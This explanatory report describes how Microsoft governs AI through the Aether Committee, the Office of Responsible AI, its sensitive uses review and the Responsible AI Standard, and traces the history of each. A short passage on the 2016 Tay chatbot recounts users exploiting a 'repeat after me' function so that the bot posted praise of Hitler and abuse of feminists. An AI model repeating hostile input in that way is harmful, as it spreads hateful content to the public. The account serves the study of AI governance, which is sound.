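# Microsoft's Aether Committee, Office of Responsible AI and Sensitive Uses Review

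## What are these three bodies, and why did Microsoft create them?

Microsoft created the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) and the sensitive uses review between 2016 and 2019 to govern how it develops and sells artificial intelligence. Aether is a committee of researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff from across the company that advises senior executives and product teams. ORA, which Microsoft formed in 2019 inside its legal department, writes the company's rules for AI. The sensitive uses review is a procedure rather than a body. Staff report a proposed product or sale that could do certain kinds of serious harm, and a panel of experts examines the case.

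*Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, defines a use as sensitive if it or its misuse has a significant probability of causing someone significant physical or psychological injury, damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities (credit, work, housing, schooling, benefits), or undermining human rights such as privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. Meeting any one of these criteria, or triggers, is enough.

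If a bank asked Microsoft for a system that decides who gets a loan, Aether might advise on how to measure whether such systems treat different groups of borrowers fairly, but its advice would not be binding. ORA writes the requirements that Microsoft's teams must meet when they build such systems. The sensitive uses review would examine this bank's system, because access to credit is one of the listed life opportunities, and could end in guidance, limits on the deal or a refusal. In ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* (2020), Natasha Crampton, the head of ORA, described her office as the "governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. According to Microsoft's training material, the Senior Leadership Team, made up of the chief executive and other top executives, makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases.

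Satya Nadella is Microsoft's chief executive, and Brad Smith, a lawyer, is its president. Smith co-founded Aether with Eric Horvitz, the computer scientist who chaired the committee and was then director of Microsoft Research. Crampton was lead counsel to Aether before she set up ORA, according to her UN Global Compact biography. In a 2023 post for Microsoft, she wrote that she reports to Smith. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, chair the Responsible AI Council, the executive forum that oversees the whole programme.

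### The Tay chatbot

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search division released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. By Friday the company had apologised for it, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users, and wanted to know whether something similar would appeal to Americans aged 18 to 24. The developers of the new chatbot, Tay, had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested it, but within 24 hours of the launch a group of users found a weakness and exploited it together. According to ITPro, they used a "repeat after me" function, and it remains unclear whether Microsoft built it in or the bot picked it up. Tay was soon posting praise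 of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Microsoft took it off Twitter after 16 hours, according to CTech's *Bird's eye view* (2023).

Lee admitted a "critical oversight" and promised to fix the weakness. He didn't announce a committee, new rules or an extra step before release. If anything, he argued for more exposure, saying that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so developers have to try AI out carefully with many people, often in public.

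Nadella took a similar line six months later, in September 2016. When Quartz asked what concrete steps had followed from his talk of accountable machines, he spoke of principles and of a "design sensibility" among developers, and said he did not want to think of the matter as keeping a scorecard. Asked about Tay, he said he had learned from it to build AI that can withstand attack, and that it had raised the question of what quality assurance means for a system that learns from the public. He described no governing body in the interview.

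### When Aether began

Microsoft's own publications give different founding dates for the Aether Committee. *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020) gives 2016, as does Horvitz's website. Crampton gave 2017 in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI* (2023), as did Owen Larter, a policy director at the company, on a slide in *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI* (2023). A third date, 2018, comes from a misunderstanding. On 29 March 2018, Nadella told all staff that two executives "have established" the committee, in an email that Microsoft published as *Satya Nadella email to employees*. The same day, Pressman's Fortune article *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Is Tearing Up the Windows Business* (2018) presented it as a new unit.

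The evidence from the time favours 2017. On 12 July 2017, the day of a Microsoft AI event in London, the company said it was setting up an ethics panel with members from every division, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new lab to explore multi-purpose AI, adds ethics panel* (2017). CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership* (2017) says Microsoft "will create" the panel. A week after the event, Horvitz (2017), in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, called the announcement recent. Horvitz's website gives the 2016 date but, a few paragraphs later, refers to 2017 as the committee's first year. Both statements of the 2016 date come from 2020 or later. Perhaps Horvitz and Smith agreed on the idea in late 2016 and the committee started work the next year. The evidence is solid that Aether became a working, publicly known committee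 in 2017.

Sources differ on who founded Aether. Horvitz's website credits Horvitz and Smith, whereas Nadella's email credits Smith and Harry Shum. Shum had led Microsoft's AI and Research Group, which included Horvitz's laboratory, since the company announced the group's formation in September 2016 (Microsoft, 2016). Nadella was probably naming the executives who sponsored the committee, and so left out Horvitz, the scientist who ran it.

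Aether's full name has also changed. In 2017 and 2018, Horvitz and Nadella both gave it as "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research". By 2020, Microsoft was using "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research", which keeps the acronym but broadens the stated subject from ethics to consequences in general. Microsoft did not announce the change in the 2020 document, and outside writers still used the older name that year.

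ORA appears to have been created in 2019, the year given by both Crampton and Horvitz's website. ITPro dated its creation to 2018, but reported in the same article that Crampton led it from July 2019. According to McQuire's *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum* (2020), Microsoft presented the office to the public in January 2020.

After founding Aether but before founding ORA, Microsoft adopted the six principles that all its later rules refer to: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It published them in January 2018 in a book, *The Future Computed*. Smith and Shum discussed the book's foreword in Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018).

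| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2016 | Microsoft releases Tay and withdraws it within a day | ITPro; Microsoft |
| June 2016 | Nadella publishes a first list of AI principles in the online magazine Slate | CCS Insight; ITPro |
| September 2016 | Microsoft forms its AI and Research Group under Shum | Microsoft |
| 12 July 2017 | Microsoft announces Aether | SiliconANGLE |
| 2017 | An Aether working group proposes the criteria for sensitive uses | Horvitz's website |
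| January 2018 | Microsoft publishes *The Future Computed* | Axios |
| 29 March 2018 | Nadella tells all staff about Aether | Nadella |
| 2018 | Microsoft adopts separate principles for facial recognition | Larter |
| 2019 | Microsoft forms ORA, which takes over the sensitive uses review and issues the first Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook | Horvitz's website; Larter |

### How much Tay had to do with it

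Journalists have presented these bodies as a result of Tay. ITPro called the chatbot a wake-up call for a company with few internal processes for governing AI, and described a progression from Tay to Nadella's Slate article and then to Aether and ORA. CTech went further, stating that Microsoft's responsible AI department "was, in fact, established as a result of this experience". That was the reporter's claim, though. Sarah Bird, the Microsoft engineering leader CTech was interviewing, said only that Tay had been "a very important learning experience". Crampton doesn't mention Tay in any of the remarks ITPro quoted.

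Microsoft's executives have made narrower claims. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said that the Tay episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Crampton came closest to tying Tay to an institution. Speaking in Brussels in early 2020, she called Tay and the 2018 failure of Microsoft's facial recognition on certain skin tones "instrumental" in shaping ORA's policies, though McQuire quotes only that one word directly. In a podcast interview, Scott described Tay as "one of the catalyzing events" that made the company take AI safety and ethics seriously (Mollman, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, 2023). The podcast came out three days after Microsoft unveiled a new chatbot, Bing Chat, so Scott had good reason to present Tay as a lesson learned.

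These are all statements by interested parties about their own motives, and most were made years later. What Microsoft said when it created Aether deserves more weight, and it hardly mentioned Tay then. Horvitz's 2017 post cited growing debate about AI in high-stakes areas such as transport and criminal justice. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft was responding to concerns from consumers, rights groups and scientists. Nadella's 2018 email introduced the committee alongside work on detecting bias and complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In the Axios interview, Shum, whose concern was bias, wished for tests that every AI system would have to pass before it shipped, and conceded that Microsoft was "not there yet".

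The silence is weak evidence, because companies do not like to bring up their embarrassments at launch events. Larter's 2023 timeline and another that a Microsoft manager showed in Verdon (2025), *Responsible AI at Microsoft*, both begin with Nadella's Slate article and leave out the chatbot, but that means little for the same reason.

Tay may also have influenced Aether indirectly, which is more plausible than a direct influence. Soon after the chatbot failed, Nadella said that bots should be "trustworthy" and "inclusive and respectful", and that Tay had not met that standard, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. He published an article listing his principles in June. When Microsoft announced Aether a year later, one of the panel's first tasks was to turn that list into a design guide for products, as CCS Insight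 reported. Tay therefore plausibly shaped the principles that gave the committee some of its first work. The link between Tay and the principles is the weaker part of this explanation, because much of the industry was moving in the same direction and Nadella might well have written the same article without Tay.

That wider movement is the best documented of the rival explanations. In 2016 Microsoft helped to found the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies formed to draw up shared ethical guidelines, and Horvitz was its founding co-chair. SiliconANGLE described Aether as in effect an internal version of the partnership. A case study by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, which VentureBeat covered in 2020, found that companies and governments had issued about 85 sets of AI principles since 2016. Microsoft had just joined such an effort and its chief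 executive had published a list of principles, so it had reason to set up a committee whether or not one of its chatbots had failed publicly.

Concerns about facial recognition and government contracts are more likely to explain why Microsoft created ORA than why it created Aether. The skin-tone failures that Crampton cited came to a head in 2018, after Aether had begun work, so they can help explain ORA but not Aether's founding. Newman, who interviewed Horvitz among others, found that Aether had helped write company policy on contracts with the US Department of Defense and settle a question about facial recognition in a federal prison. Aether took up these cases after it was founded, and they may well have persuaded Microsoft that advice was not enough and that it needed an office with authority over rules. However, neither Crampton nor Horvitz has described a particular contract as the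 reason for ORA.

The triggers are some evidence of what worried Microsoft. Aether's working group proposed them in 2017, about a year after Tay, and they have barely changed since, according to Horvitz's website. They cover systems that could deprive someone of a loan, a job or a legal right, injure them, or interfere with their freedoms. A lending model or a police camera clearly fits that description, but a chatbot that insults strangers fits only if someone argues that the insults amount to psychological injury or an affront to human dignity.

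## How did the Aether Committee work?

The Aether Committee had two levels. The main committee, chaired by Eric Horvitz, agreed on advice to Microsoft's executives. Below it, working groups researched particular subjects, built tools for engineers and, in the early years, examined individual products and sales. Specialists in each subject co-chaired the working groups, according to Horvitz's website.

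Nadella described Aether as a meeting of senior leaders from across the company, who would draft internal policies and work out how to respond to specific problems (quoted in Horvitz, 2022, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance*). Microsoft wrote in *Putting principles into practice*, a guide for other organisations, that engineering leaders sat on the committee and engineers who worked on AI joined the working groups. It wanted close contact between the advisers and the people building the products. It recommended that other companies form such a committee as soon as they invest in AI engineering, even if their first product is a year or more away.

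The committee's size is uncertain. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, gives "about 23 members from each major department", which could mean 23 people in all or 23 from every department. A total of 23 is more likely, because 23 from every department would be too many people to discuss a case together. None of Microsoft's descriptions of the committee mentions an outside member, so the people who assessed a product's risks worked for the company that hoped to sell it.

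### The working groups

Microsoft usually lists six working groups. *Realizing the Promise of AI* (Nguyen, Miller and Way, December 2020), a Microsoft training presentation, shows seven, and Newman's Berkeley case study gives the same number. The extra group is Human Attention and Cognition. Microsoft has not explained why its other lists leave it out.

| Working group | What it worked on | Output on the same subject |
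|---|---|---|
| Fairness and Bias | Systems that treat groups of people unequally | Fairlearn, a tool for measuring and reducing bias |
| Intelligibility and Explainability | Making AI recommendations easier to understand | InterpretML, a tool for examining how a model reaches its results |
| Reliability and Safety | How systems fail | Error Terrain Analysis, a tool for studying a model's errors |
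| Human–AI Interaction and Collaboration | How people and AI systems should work together | Design guidelines and the HAX Toolkit |
| Engineering Practices | Good practice for teams that build AI | No specific tool identified |
| Sensitive Uses | Products and sales that could do serious harm | The triggers, and advice on individual cases |
| Human Attention and Cognition | Judging by its name, AI's effects on attention and thinking | No specific tool identified |

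In its 2020 account, Microsoft credits the tools to the working groups collectively. The table matches tools to groups by subject, so a group may not have built every tool listed beside its name.

A lending project shows the problem that the fairness tools address. Microsoft trained an existing risk model on a lender's data and audited it before the lender put the system into use. The model approved only low-risk loans, as intended, but every approved borrower was a man, because the lender's loan officers had historically favoured men. Microsoft does not say that Aether carried out the audit, but Fairlearn is designed for this kind of check.

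### The fairness checklist and media provenance

Some of Aether's work was meant for people outside Microsoft. VentureBeat reported that in March 2020, leaders at Microsoft Research, together with Aether and nearly 50 engineers from a dozen organisations, released an ethics checklist for people who build AI. The checklist, by Michael Madaio and colleagues, dealt with fairness. The engineers gave its designers experience to draw on beyond Microsoft's own. Aether could not require teams to use the checklist, so its effect depended on teams choosing to use it or on someone else requiring it.

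The committee had a wider effect through its work on media provenance, the record of where a photograph or video came from and how people have altered it. Aether set up a project on the subject in 2019. According to Horvitz, its experts concluded that software for detecting AI-generated fakes would fail. They therefore looked for ways to certify the origin and edit history of genuine material instead.

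That project led Microsoft to found Project Origin with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times. Microsoft then co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose other members included Adobe and Intel. C2PA released an open technical standard in January 2022. More than 100 companies now belong to the coalition, according to Eric Horvitz's website. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how the company still uses the standard, pairing C2PA records with watermarks to label AI-generated content.

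This is probably Aether's most lasting product. It is evidence of technical skill and good contacts, but little evidence of whether the committee could change a Microsoft product that executives wanted to ship.

### How a question reached the executives

Before ORA took over the programme, Aether's advice on risky products began in the Sensitive Uses working group, which studied each case in detail, compared it with earlier decisions and drafted guidance for the product team. The group passed difficult or novel cases to the main committee, which discussed and refined the draft. The committee took unresolved questions to the Senior Leadership Team. According to Horvitz's website, the executives received a summary of the case and the results of both discussions, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

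One of Microsoft's published cases follows the first part of this route. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops. By then ORA existed, so a Responsible AI Champ and ORA's staff gathered the facts before sending the question to Aether's working group. Microsoft concluded that the technology was not mature enough and that mistaken identifications could lead to wrongful arrests. It explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea.

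Microsoft does not mention the main committee or the executives in its account of the case, so the working group's discussion was apparently enough. Otherwise, the main committee would have considered the question and advised senior leaders. Microsoft writes that "we determined" the outcome but does not say who decided. The company followed the group's reasoning, but it is unclear from the case whether the group could have refused the sale by itself.

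Aether's formal role was only advisory, according to Microsoft's guide. In the most important cases, the Senior Leadership Team could accept or reject its recommendations. In other cases, its advice went to the project team. Microsoft says Aether sometimes advised teams not to proceed, but does not say what happened if a team disagreed.

Horvitz's website suggests that the working group had more power. It describes a process of review, guidance and "potential gating" by the reviewers before deployment, which implies that they could hold a product back. The two descriptions are compatible if a team had to wait for the review but executives could overrule its result, though neither source states such a rule.

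Employees in any department could also raise concerns about AI through Microsoft's Ask-AETHER phone line. According to Wright, the committee wrote reports on those concerns and sent them to senior management. Wright gives no figures for how many people used the line or how often executives acted on a report.

### The Berkeley case study

Much of what outsiders know about this structure comes from Newman's *Decision Points in AI Governance*, which Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in 2020. Newman thought debates about AI ethics had focused on what organisations should do and neglected how they could do it. The study therefore looked at three attempts to put principles into practice: Aether, OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body.

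Newman interviewed Horvitz and leaders at the other two organisations. VentureBeat reported that the study contained previously unpublished information about the committee and its seven working groups. According to Biometric Update's *3 case studies making the case that AI can be developed ethically*, they considered questions ranging from bias and reliability to possible threats to human rights.

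Interviews with leaders are more useful for learning how a committee is organised than for judging how much influence it has. Horvitz had chaired Aether from the start and had good reason to think well of it. VentureBeat does not mention interviews with product teams that had received Aether's advice, or with employees who objected to Microsoft's military work.

That military work was the hardest test of the committee in the study. In 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Department of Defense's cloud computing system, which raised doubts about Aether's influence. Wright summarises the response as being that Microsoft's AI principles did not rule out working with the military as long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Aether never published an official objection, but it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year.

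That concern and Aether's part in writing the policy on defence contracts suggest that the committee had access to the executives and used it to influence the terms of military work. The published accounts do not show that it opposed the cloud contract. They also do not describe the concern or the executives' response, so it is impossible to tell whether the advice changed Microsoft's plans.

Newman concluded that Aether illustrates the need for ethical leadership from the top of a company, but warned that it might not be an ideal model for others. Newman also predicted that early efforts like Microsoft's would be especially influential, because organisations find it hard to abandon arrangements once they have built technology and rules around them. In a summary of the study, Wright welcomes both the phone line and the involvement of executives, then writes that Aether's "true impact is still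 to be seen", though it is unclear whether that judgement is Newman's or Wright's. The judgement was reasonable in 2020, since the published accounts of the study explain how advice reached the executives but not how often they took it.

### What became of Aether after ORA took over casework

Microsoft probably handed the sensitive uses programme over to ORA gradually. In a December 2020 presentation, Nguyen and colleagues described ORA as receiving and sorting the cases, but still listed Sensitive Uses as an Aether working group. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* also describes Champs bringing the hard cases to that group. ORA seems to have managed the programme for at least a year while Aether's experts kept discussing its most difficult cases. Horvitz's website now describes ORA as running the whole review.

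Aether's experts also worked closely with ORA on the Responsible AI Standard. After that, the committee concentrated on advice about new technologies, mainly through what Microsoft calls Laser studies. In a Laser study, experts from several teams spend weeks or months examining an emerging technology, then report to senior leaders, recommending immediate safeguards and longer-term research.

One such study examined GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes computer code, before its general release. Aether's experts worried that it would produce insecure code, leak information, generate offensive content and encourage programmers to rely on it too much. They made more than 30 requests. Horvitz listed new safety features and intensive monitoring among the results. His account is better evidence of influence than anything published about the Berkeley study, but he chaired the committee and did not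 say how many of the requests the product team accepted. Another Laser study examined GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, months before its general release, according to Horvitz's website.

Microsoft's recent reports give the committee less prominence. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists Aether as one of several teams that help to identify, measure and manage risks, alongside Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. A footnote describes the committee and its working groups as a source of expertise on current science and emerging trends. The report's description of executive oversight includes Nadella, the Responsible AI Council and a committee of the board of directors, but not Aether.

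The governance section of the 2026 report does not mention Aether. Microsoft describes the council, the vice presidents who sit on it, the Champs and the board committee. It also says that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the Responsible AI Standard. It does not name Aether among them, although some Aether members may well have taken part.

According to the same report, ORA started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine new AI capabilities, such as systems that remember their users or operate a computer, and to give product teams early guidance where no formal policy exists. Aether had kept this kind of advisory role when it gave up casework. Microsoft has not announced that it has closed the committee, and Horvitz's website still describes it as active, but ORA now does at least part of the work that once distinguished Aether from it.

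## What does the Office of Responsible AI do?

In 2020, Microsoft gave the Office of Responsible AI four functions. The office writes the company-wide rules and decides who is responsible for applying them (internal policy), and it prepares staff, customers and partners to follow good practice (enablement). It also runs the sensitive uses review (case management) and works on the laws and standards that governments and other bodies write (public policy).

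The office's enablement work reaches the most people. Every employee must take an ethics course that includes responsible AI. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that 99 per cent had completed the course by January 2025. Completion is weak evidence that engineers follow the rules afterwards.

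ORA has a global public policy team. The team's leader also sits on an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, according to Microsoft's staff profile *Amanda Craig Deckard*. ORA therefore writes rules for Microsoft's engineers and also tries to influence the laws that will bind the company. This helps Microsoft prepare for new laws, but it also makes its internal rule-maker an advocate for the company.

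### Where the office sits

ORA is part of Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs, the department that Brad Smith runs. In a June 2021 memo to the department, Smith (2021) moved the responsible AI team from a group that handled matters such as broadband and accessibility to Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, under Julie Brill, the chief privacy officer. Smith expected a wave of technology regulation and wanted most of the department's regulatory work in two growing teams. Lawyers and policy staff would deal with regulators and coordinate the company's response, while engineering and other groups would take direct responsibility for much of the work. Similarly, ORA sets requirements, and product teams carry out most of the assessments.

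Crampton probably reported to Brill at the time of the memo, since Smith did not list her among his direct reports. By May 2023 she reported to Smith, so the office had apparently moved up a level.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's IT division, instead says that ORA "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". Crampton's account is more reliable because she was naming her own manager. The article probably refers to the regular updates that a board committee receives. An office that answered directly to the board would have some independence from the executives who launch products, which ORA does not appear to have.

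### From a principle to a piece of evidence

ORA's main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft (2022) published the second version in June. It divides the company's six principles into 17 goals, and most goals into numbered requirements. A goal is an outcome that a team must secure, and a requirement is a step the team must take to achieve it (Microsoft, 2022). The Standard also recommends tools for particular requirements. The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness tell teams to follow existing company policies, so nearly all the new detail concerns the other four principles.

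For the bank that wants a system for deciding who gets a loan, the relevant principle is fairness and the relevant goal is F2. This goal covers systems that directly affect how people receive resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. Teams must design such systems to minimise disparities between demographic groups. Under requirement F2.4, the team has to write down the largest difference it will accept between the rates at which those groups receive the resource. The written target and the test results both serve as evidence.

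Suppose the team sets a limit of 5 percentage points, then finds that the system approves 60 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women. The 12-point gap exceeds the limit, so the team must reconsider its training data, the features the model uses and the algorithm, and consult a lawyer about the trade-offs. If the gap then falls to 8 points, the team must document any "justifiable factors" that explain the remaining gap, and tell customers about both.

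F2 does not require the team to reach 5 points before release, and the team chose that number itself because the Standard sets no limit. There is a reasonable case for leaving the limit open, because a figure that suits a lending model could be meaningless for a hospital, and Microsoft concedes in the same goal that it is seldom clear how to make the trade-offs. Still, F2 ensures only that the team measures fairness, tries to improve it and discloses the result, not that the system reaches any particular level of fairness.

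Some other goals have stricter rules for missed targets. If a system fails its criteria for human oversight, the team and the reviewers of its impact assessment must agree on a plan for managing the gap. For a sensitive use, the team must also consult ORA. ORA has explicit authority to decide how to proceed in one situation, when a sensitive use requires higher quality than the system's ordinary uses and the system cannot meet the criteria. It reviews the results before deciding. The bank's lending system could fall under this rule.

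The Standard also made some of Aether's earlier advice mandatory. Many elements of the 2020 fairness checklist became requirements in the 2022 version, according to a reference guide Microsoft published that December.

### The impact assessment

A team has to complete its impact assessment early, usually while it is still defining the product, and get the necessary approvals before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

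On the form, which Microsoft (2022) released as a template, the team describes what the system is for, who could benefit or suffer from it, how it might fail and how people might misuse it. The team also rates how complex the system's task is. The template's example of the most complex category is a system that generates prose from a user's prompts. Microsoft published it eight months before launching Bing Chat. Finally, the team checks every use and misuse against the three triggers and reports any match to ORA.

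In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) works through an imaginary system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The team begins by listing every use it can think of, however outlandish, and then sorts them:

| Possible use | Category |
|---|---|
| Staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended |
| Administrators schedule shifts | Intended |
| Staff refuse treatment because the system predicts a full hospital | Unsupported |
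| Insurers refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay | Unsupported |
| Staff hack the system to change nurses' shifts | Misuse |

An unsupported use is one that the team can foresee but has not designed or tested the system for. In the example, the team decides that all five uses are sensitive and submits the system for review. The exercise is worthwhile because a team that considered only its own purpose, managing beds, could easily overlook an insurer using the same prediction to deny someone cover.

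The guide allows teams to use a wide range of evidence to show that a system suits its purpose, including experiments, surveys or interviews with experts, but also marketing reports and trend analyses. The quality of the form depends on this evidence, so much depends on whether a reviewer objects to weak material.

Each part of the company decides who reviews its assessments, and teams name the reviewers on the form, following their organisation's compliance process. At a minimum, the team's PM, the manager responsible for the product, should verify that the assessment is complete.

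Microsoft describes a more developed process in its IT division. Engineers register each new system in an internal portal during the design phase and name the Responsible AI Champ who should review it. Before launch, they submit a more detailed release assessment covering the system's data, its possible harms and the safeguards against them. Specialists from ORA, security and privacy take part if the project is a sensitive use or includes generative AI. That division alone has more than 80 AI projects under way, so ORA could hardly examine everything closely. A system that meets no sensitive-use trigger and generates no content can apparently launch with a Champ as its main reviewer, so a team's answers about the triggers largely determine whether ORA looks at its work.

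### Champs, vice presidents and the board

Leaders of engineering and sales groups nominate the Champs, who do this work in addition to their full-time jobs. The Champs explain the rules to colleagues, help teams apply them, advise managers on potential harms and refer sensitive uses for review. Microsoft describes their role in its training material as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A Champ knows the product better than a lawyer in a central office would, but may have to question the plans of the leaders who nominated them.

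Microsoft started the Champs programme in 2020 and later added more senior roles, according to its 2025 filing. Lead Champs coordinate the Champs in their part of the business. Division leads run the process across a division and keep its responsible corporate vice president informed. That vice president is accountable for the division's compliance and sits on the Responsible AI Council.

The council, which Smith and Scott chair, meets quarterly. Crampton wrote in her 2023 post for Microsoft that it brought together research, policy and engineering teams, including Aether and ORA, and the senior business leaders accountable for carrying out the rules. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which sits above the council, receives regular progress reports and gives guidance.

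This structure gives responsibility to people who can give orders to engineers, which ORA's staff generally cannot do. Vice presidents who must account for compliance in front of Microsoft's president have a reason to take it seriously. But they also have products to ship, and the published descriptions do not explain what happens when the two duties conflict.

By early 2025 Microsoft counted more than 540 people in its responsible AI community, over half of them working on the subject full-time. That total includes researchers, engineers, Aether members and the AI Red Team, so ORA's size can't be inferred from it.

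A group called Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE) gave engineering groups systems and tools for carrying out ORA's policies. In a 2021 post on Adobe's blog, Microsoft presented RAISE as the third central team beside Aether and ORA. Microsoft had concluded from its work on the GDPR that a large company needs such tools to apply a new rule consistently. It called the planned set of tools and practices a "paved road". The 2025 filing lists a responsible AI engineering team but does not use the name RAISE there, so the company may have renamed or absorbed the group.

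### Versions of the Standard

| Version | Main features | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First set of internal requirements | Apparently not |
| June 2022 | 17 goals, with requirements and recommended tools | Yes, in an edited form |
| 2025–2026 | Separate developer and deployer chapters; core and scenario requirements | Microsoft has published summaries |

The first version seems to have been partly a trial. Two years after writing that version, Microsoft still called preparing the Standard an iterative process in the 2021 post, and said it was working with engineering and sales teams to find out what worked. A core group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists then wrote the 2022 version, drawing on internal studies of how product teams had understood the proposed requirements. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before publishing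 the 2022 version.

The 2022 Standard assumes that an AI system has a list of intended uses that its makers can test. This suits a lending model, but is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model that other teams build into dozens of products, or to an agent that combines several models and acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on newer capabilities in 2024 and 2025, then rebuilt the whole Standard. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the new version at the start of September 2026.

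Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new structure. The developer chapter covers what the company builds, with separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. The deployer chapter, which earlier versions lacked, covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies, for its own staff or for external use. Before deploying one, staff must assess the supplier's documentation and the risks of their particular use. They monitor the application after launch and tell users about its limitations, according to the report's companion web page.

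Core requirements apply to every technology of a given type. The first is to "know" the technology by working out whether any of its capabilities or uses need further assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a chatbot that remembers its users between conversations would have to meet the core requirements for applications as well as the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Under that policy, teams must use techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and add stronger protections for young people. ORA can now revise the rules for one scenario without rewriting the rest.

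Microsoft has released its policy for the most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework, which fits into the new Standard. But the 2022 edition appears to be the latest version of the Standard that outsiders can read in full, so they can no longer compare most of Microsoft's current requirements with what its products do.

### How Microsoft checks compliance

Most of the checking relies on records that product teams create. Reviewers approve the impact assessment, and the portal logs each project. Teams must compare their systems with the triggers again every year and refer to ORA any problems they cannot resolve. Generative products now also pass a central review before release, and Microsoft has added quality checks on how it assigns their risk levels. Employees can report concerns through a whistleblowing process that the company recently updated to cover AI.

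These checks work best when a team is honest and careful. The 2022 Standard includes no surprise audits and no penalty for skipping a requirement. Microsoft may have such rules elsewhere, especially since it edited the text for publication.

Outsiders examine parts of the programme. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the company holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot. This is the strongest external evidence that Microsoft has a working system of policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, but it does not show that a particular product met its team's targets.

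Outside testers examine products more directly. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and attack testing. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These testers can find that a model is dangerous, but they would need access to the internal records to find out whether its developers followed the Standard.

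The public can see some of the final documentation. The 2022 Standard requires a Transparency Note, a guide to a system's uses and limitations, for platform services that Microsoft offers to outside customers. Access is narrower for some other products. Microsoft gives the note for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports, to customers and prospective customers who ask. In the lending example, a customer should be able to learn about the remaining 8-point gap. An outsider who wanted to check that figure or find out who approved the system would need test results and an impact assessment that the Standard does not require Microsoft to publish.

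## How does a sensitive uses review proceed?

A sensitive uses review starts when an employee notices that a product or sale could meet one of the three triggers and reports it. A Responsible AI Champ and ORA's staff gather the facts and look for a similar case that Microsoft has already decided. They send harder cases to a panel of experts. The project team then receives requirements to meet or, in some cases, advice to drop the project.

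### The three triggers

Microsoft's impact assessment template presents the triggers as three yes-or-no questions. The examples in the table come from Microsoft's 2026 transparency report.

| Trigger | The system could... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential impact on legal position or life opportunities | affect a person's legal status or rights, their access to credit, education, work, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare, or the terms on which they get these things | A system that decides who gets healthcare first |
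| Risk of physical or psychological injury | cause someone significant physical or psychological injury | A safety alert system in an industrial workplace |
| Threat to human rights | restrict or undermine a person's ability to exercise their human rights | Cameras with computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble |

The system in the second example carries a risk of injury even if everyone uses it as intended, because workers who rely on a safety alert can be hurt when it fails to sound.

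Horvitz showed a longer version of the triggers in a 2022 talk. In that version, legal status includes whether someone is legally a minor, a parent, a guardian or a person with a disability, as well as their marital, immigration and citizenship status. The human rights listed include privacy, freedom of movement and equal protection in the criminal justice system.

Microsoft's training material gives employees a somewhat different version of the triggers. It describes the first as a use that might directly result in the denial of an important service. The template clearly covers a bank's system that approves every applicant but charges some of them much higher interest, because the system affects the terms of credit. A salesperson who remembered only the training might not report it. The training version of the injury trigger is broader than the template's, and mentions emotional harm and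 almost any scenario that involves children or other vulnerable people.

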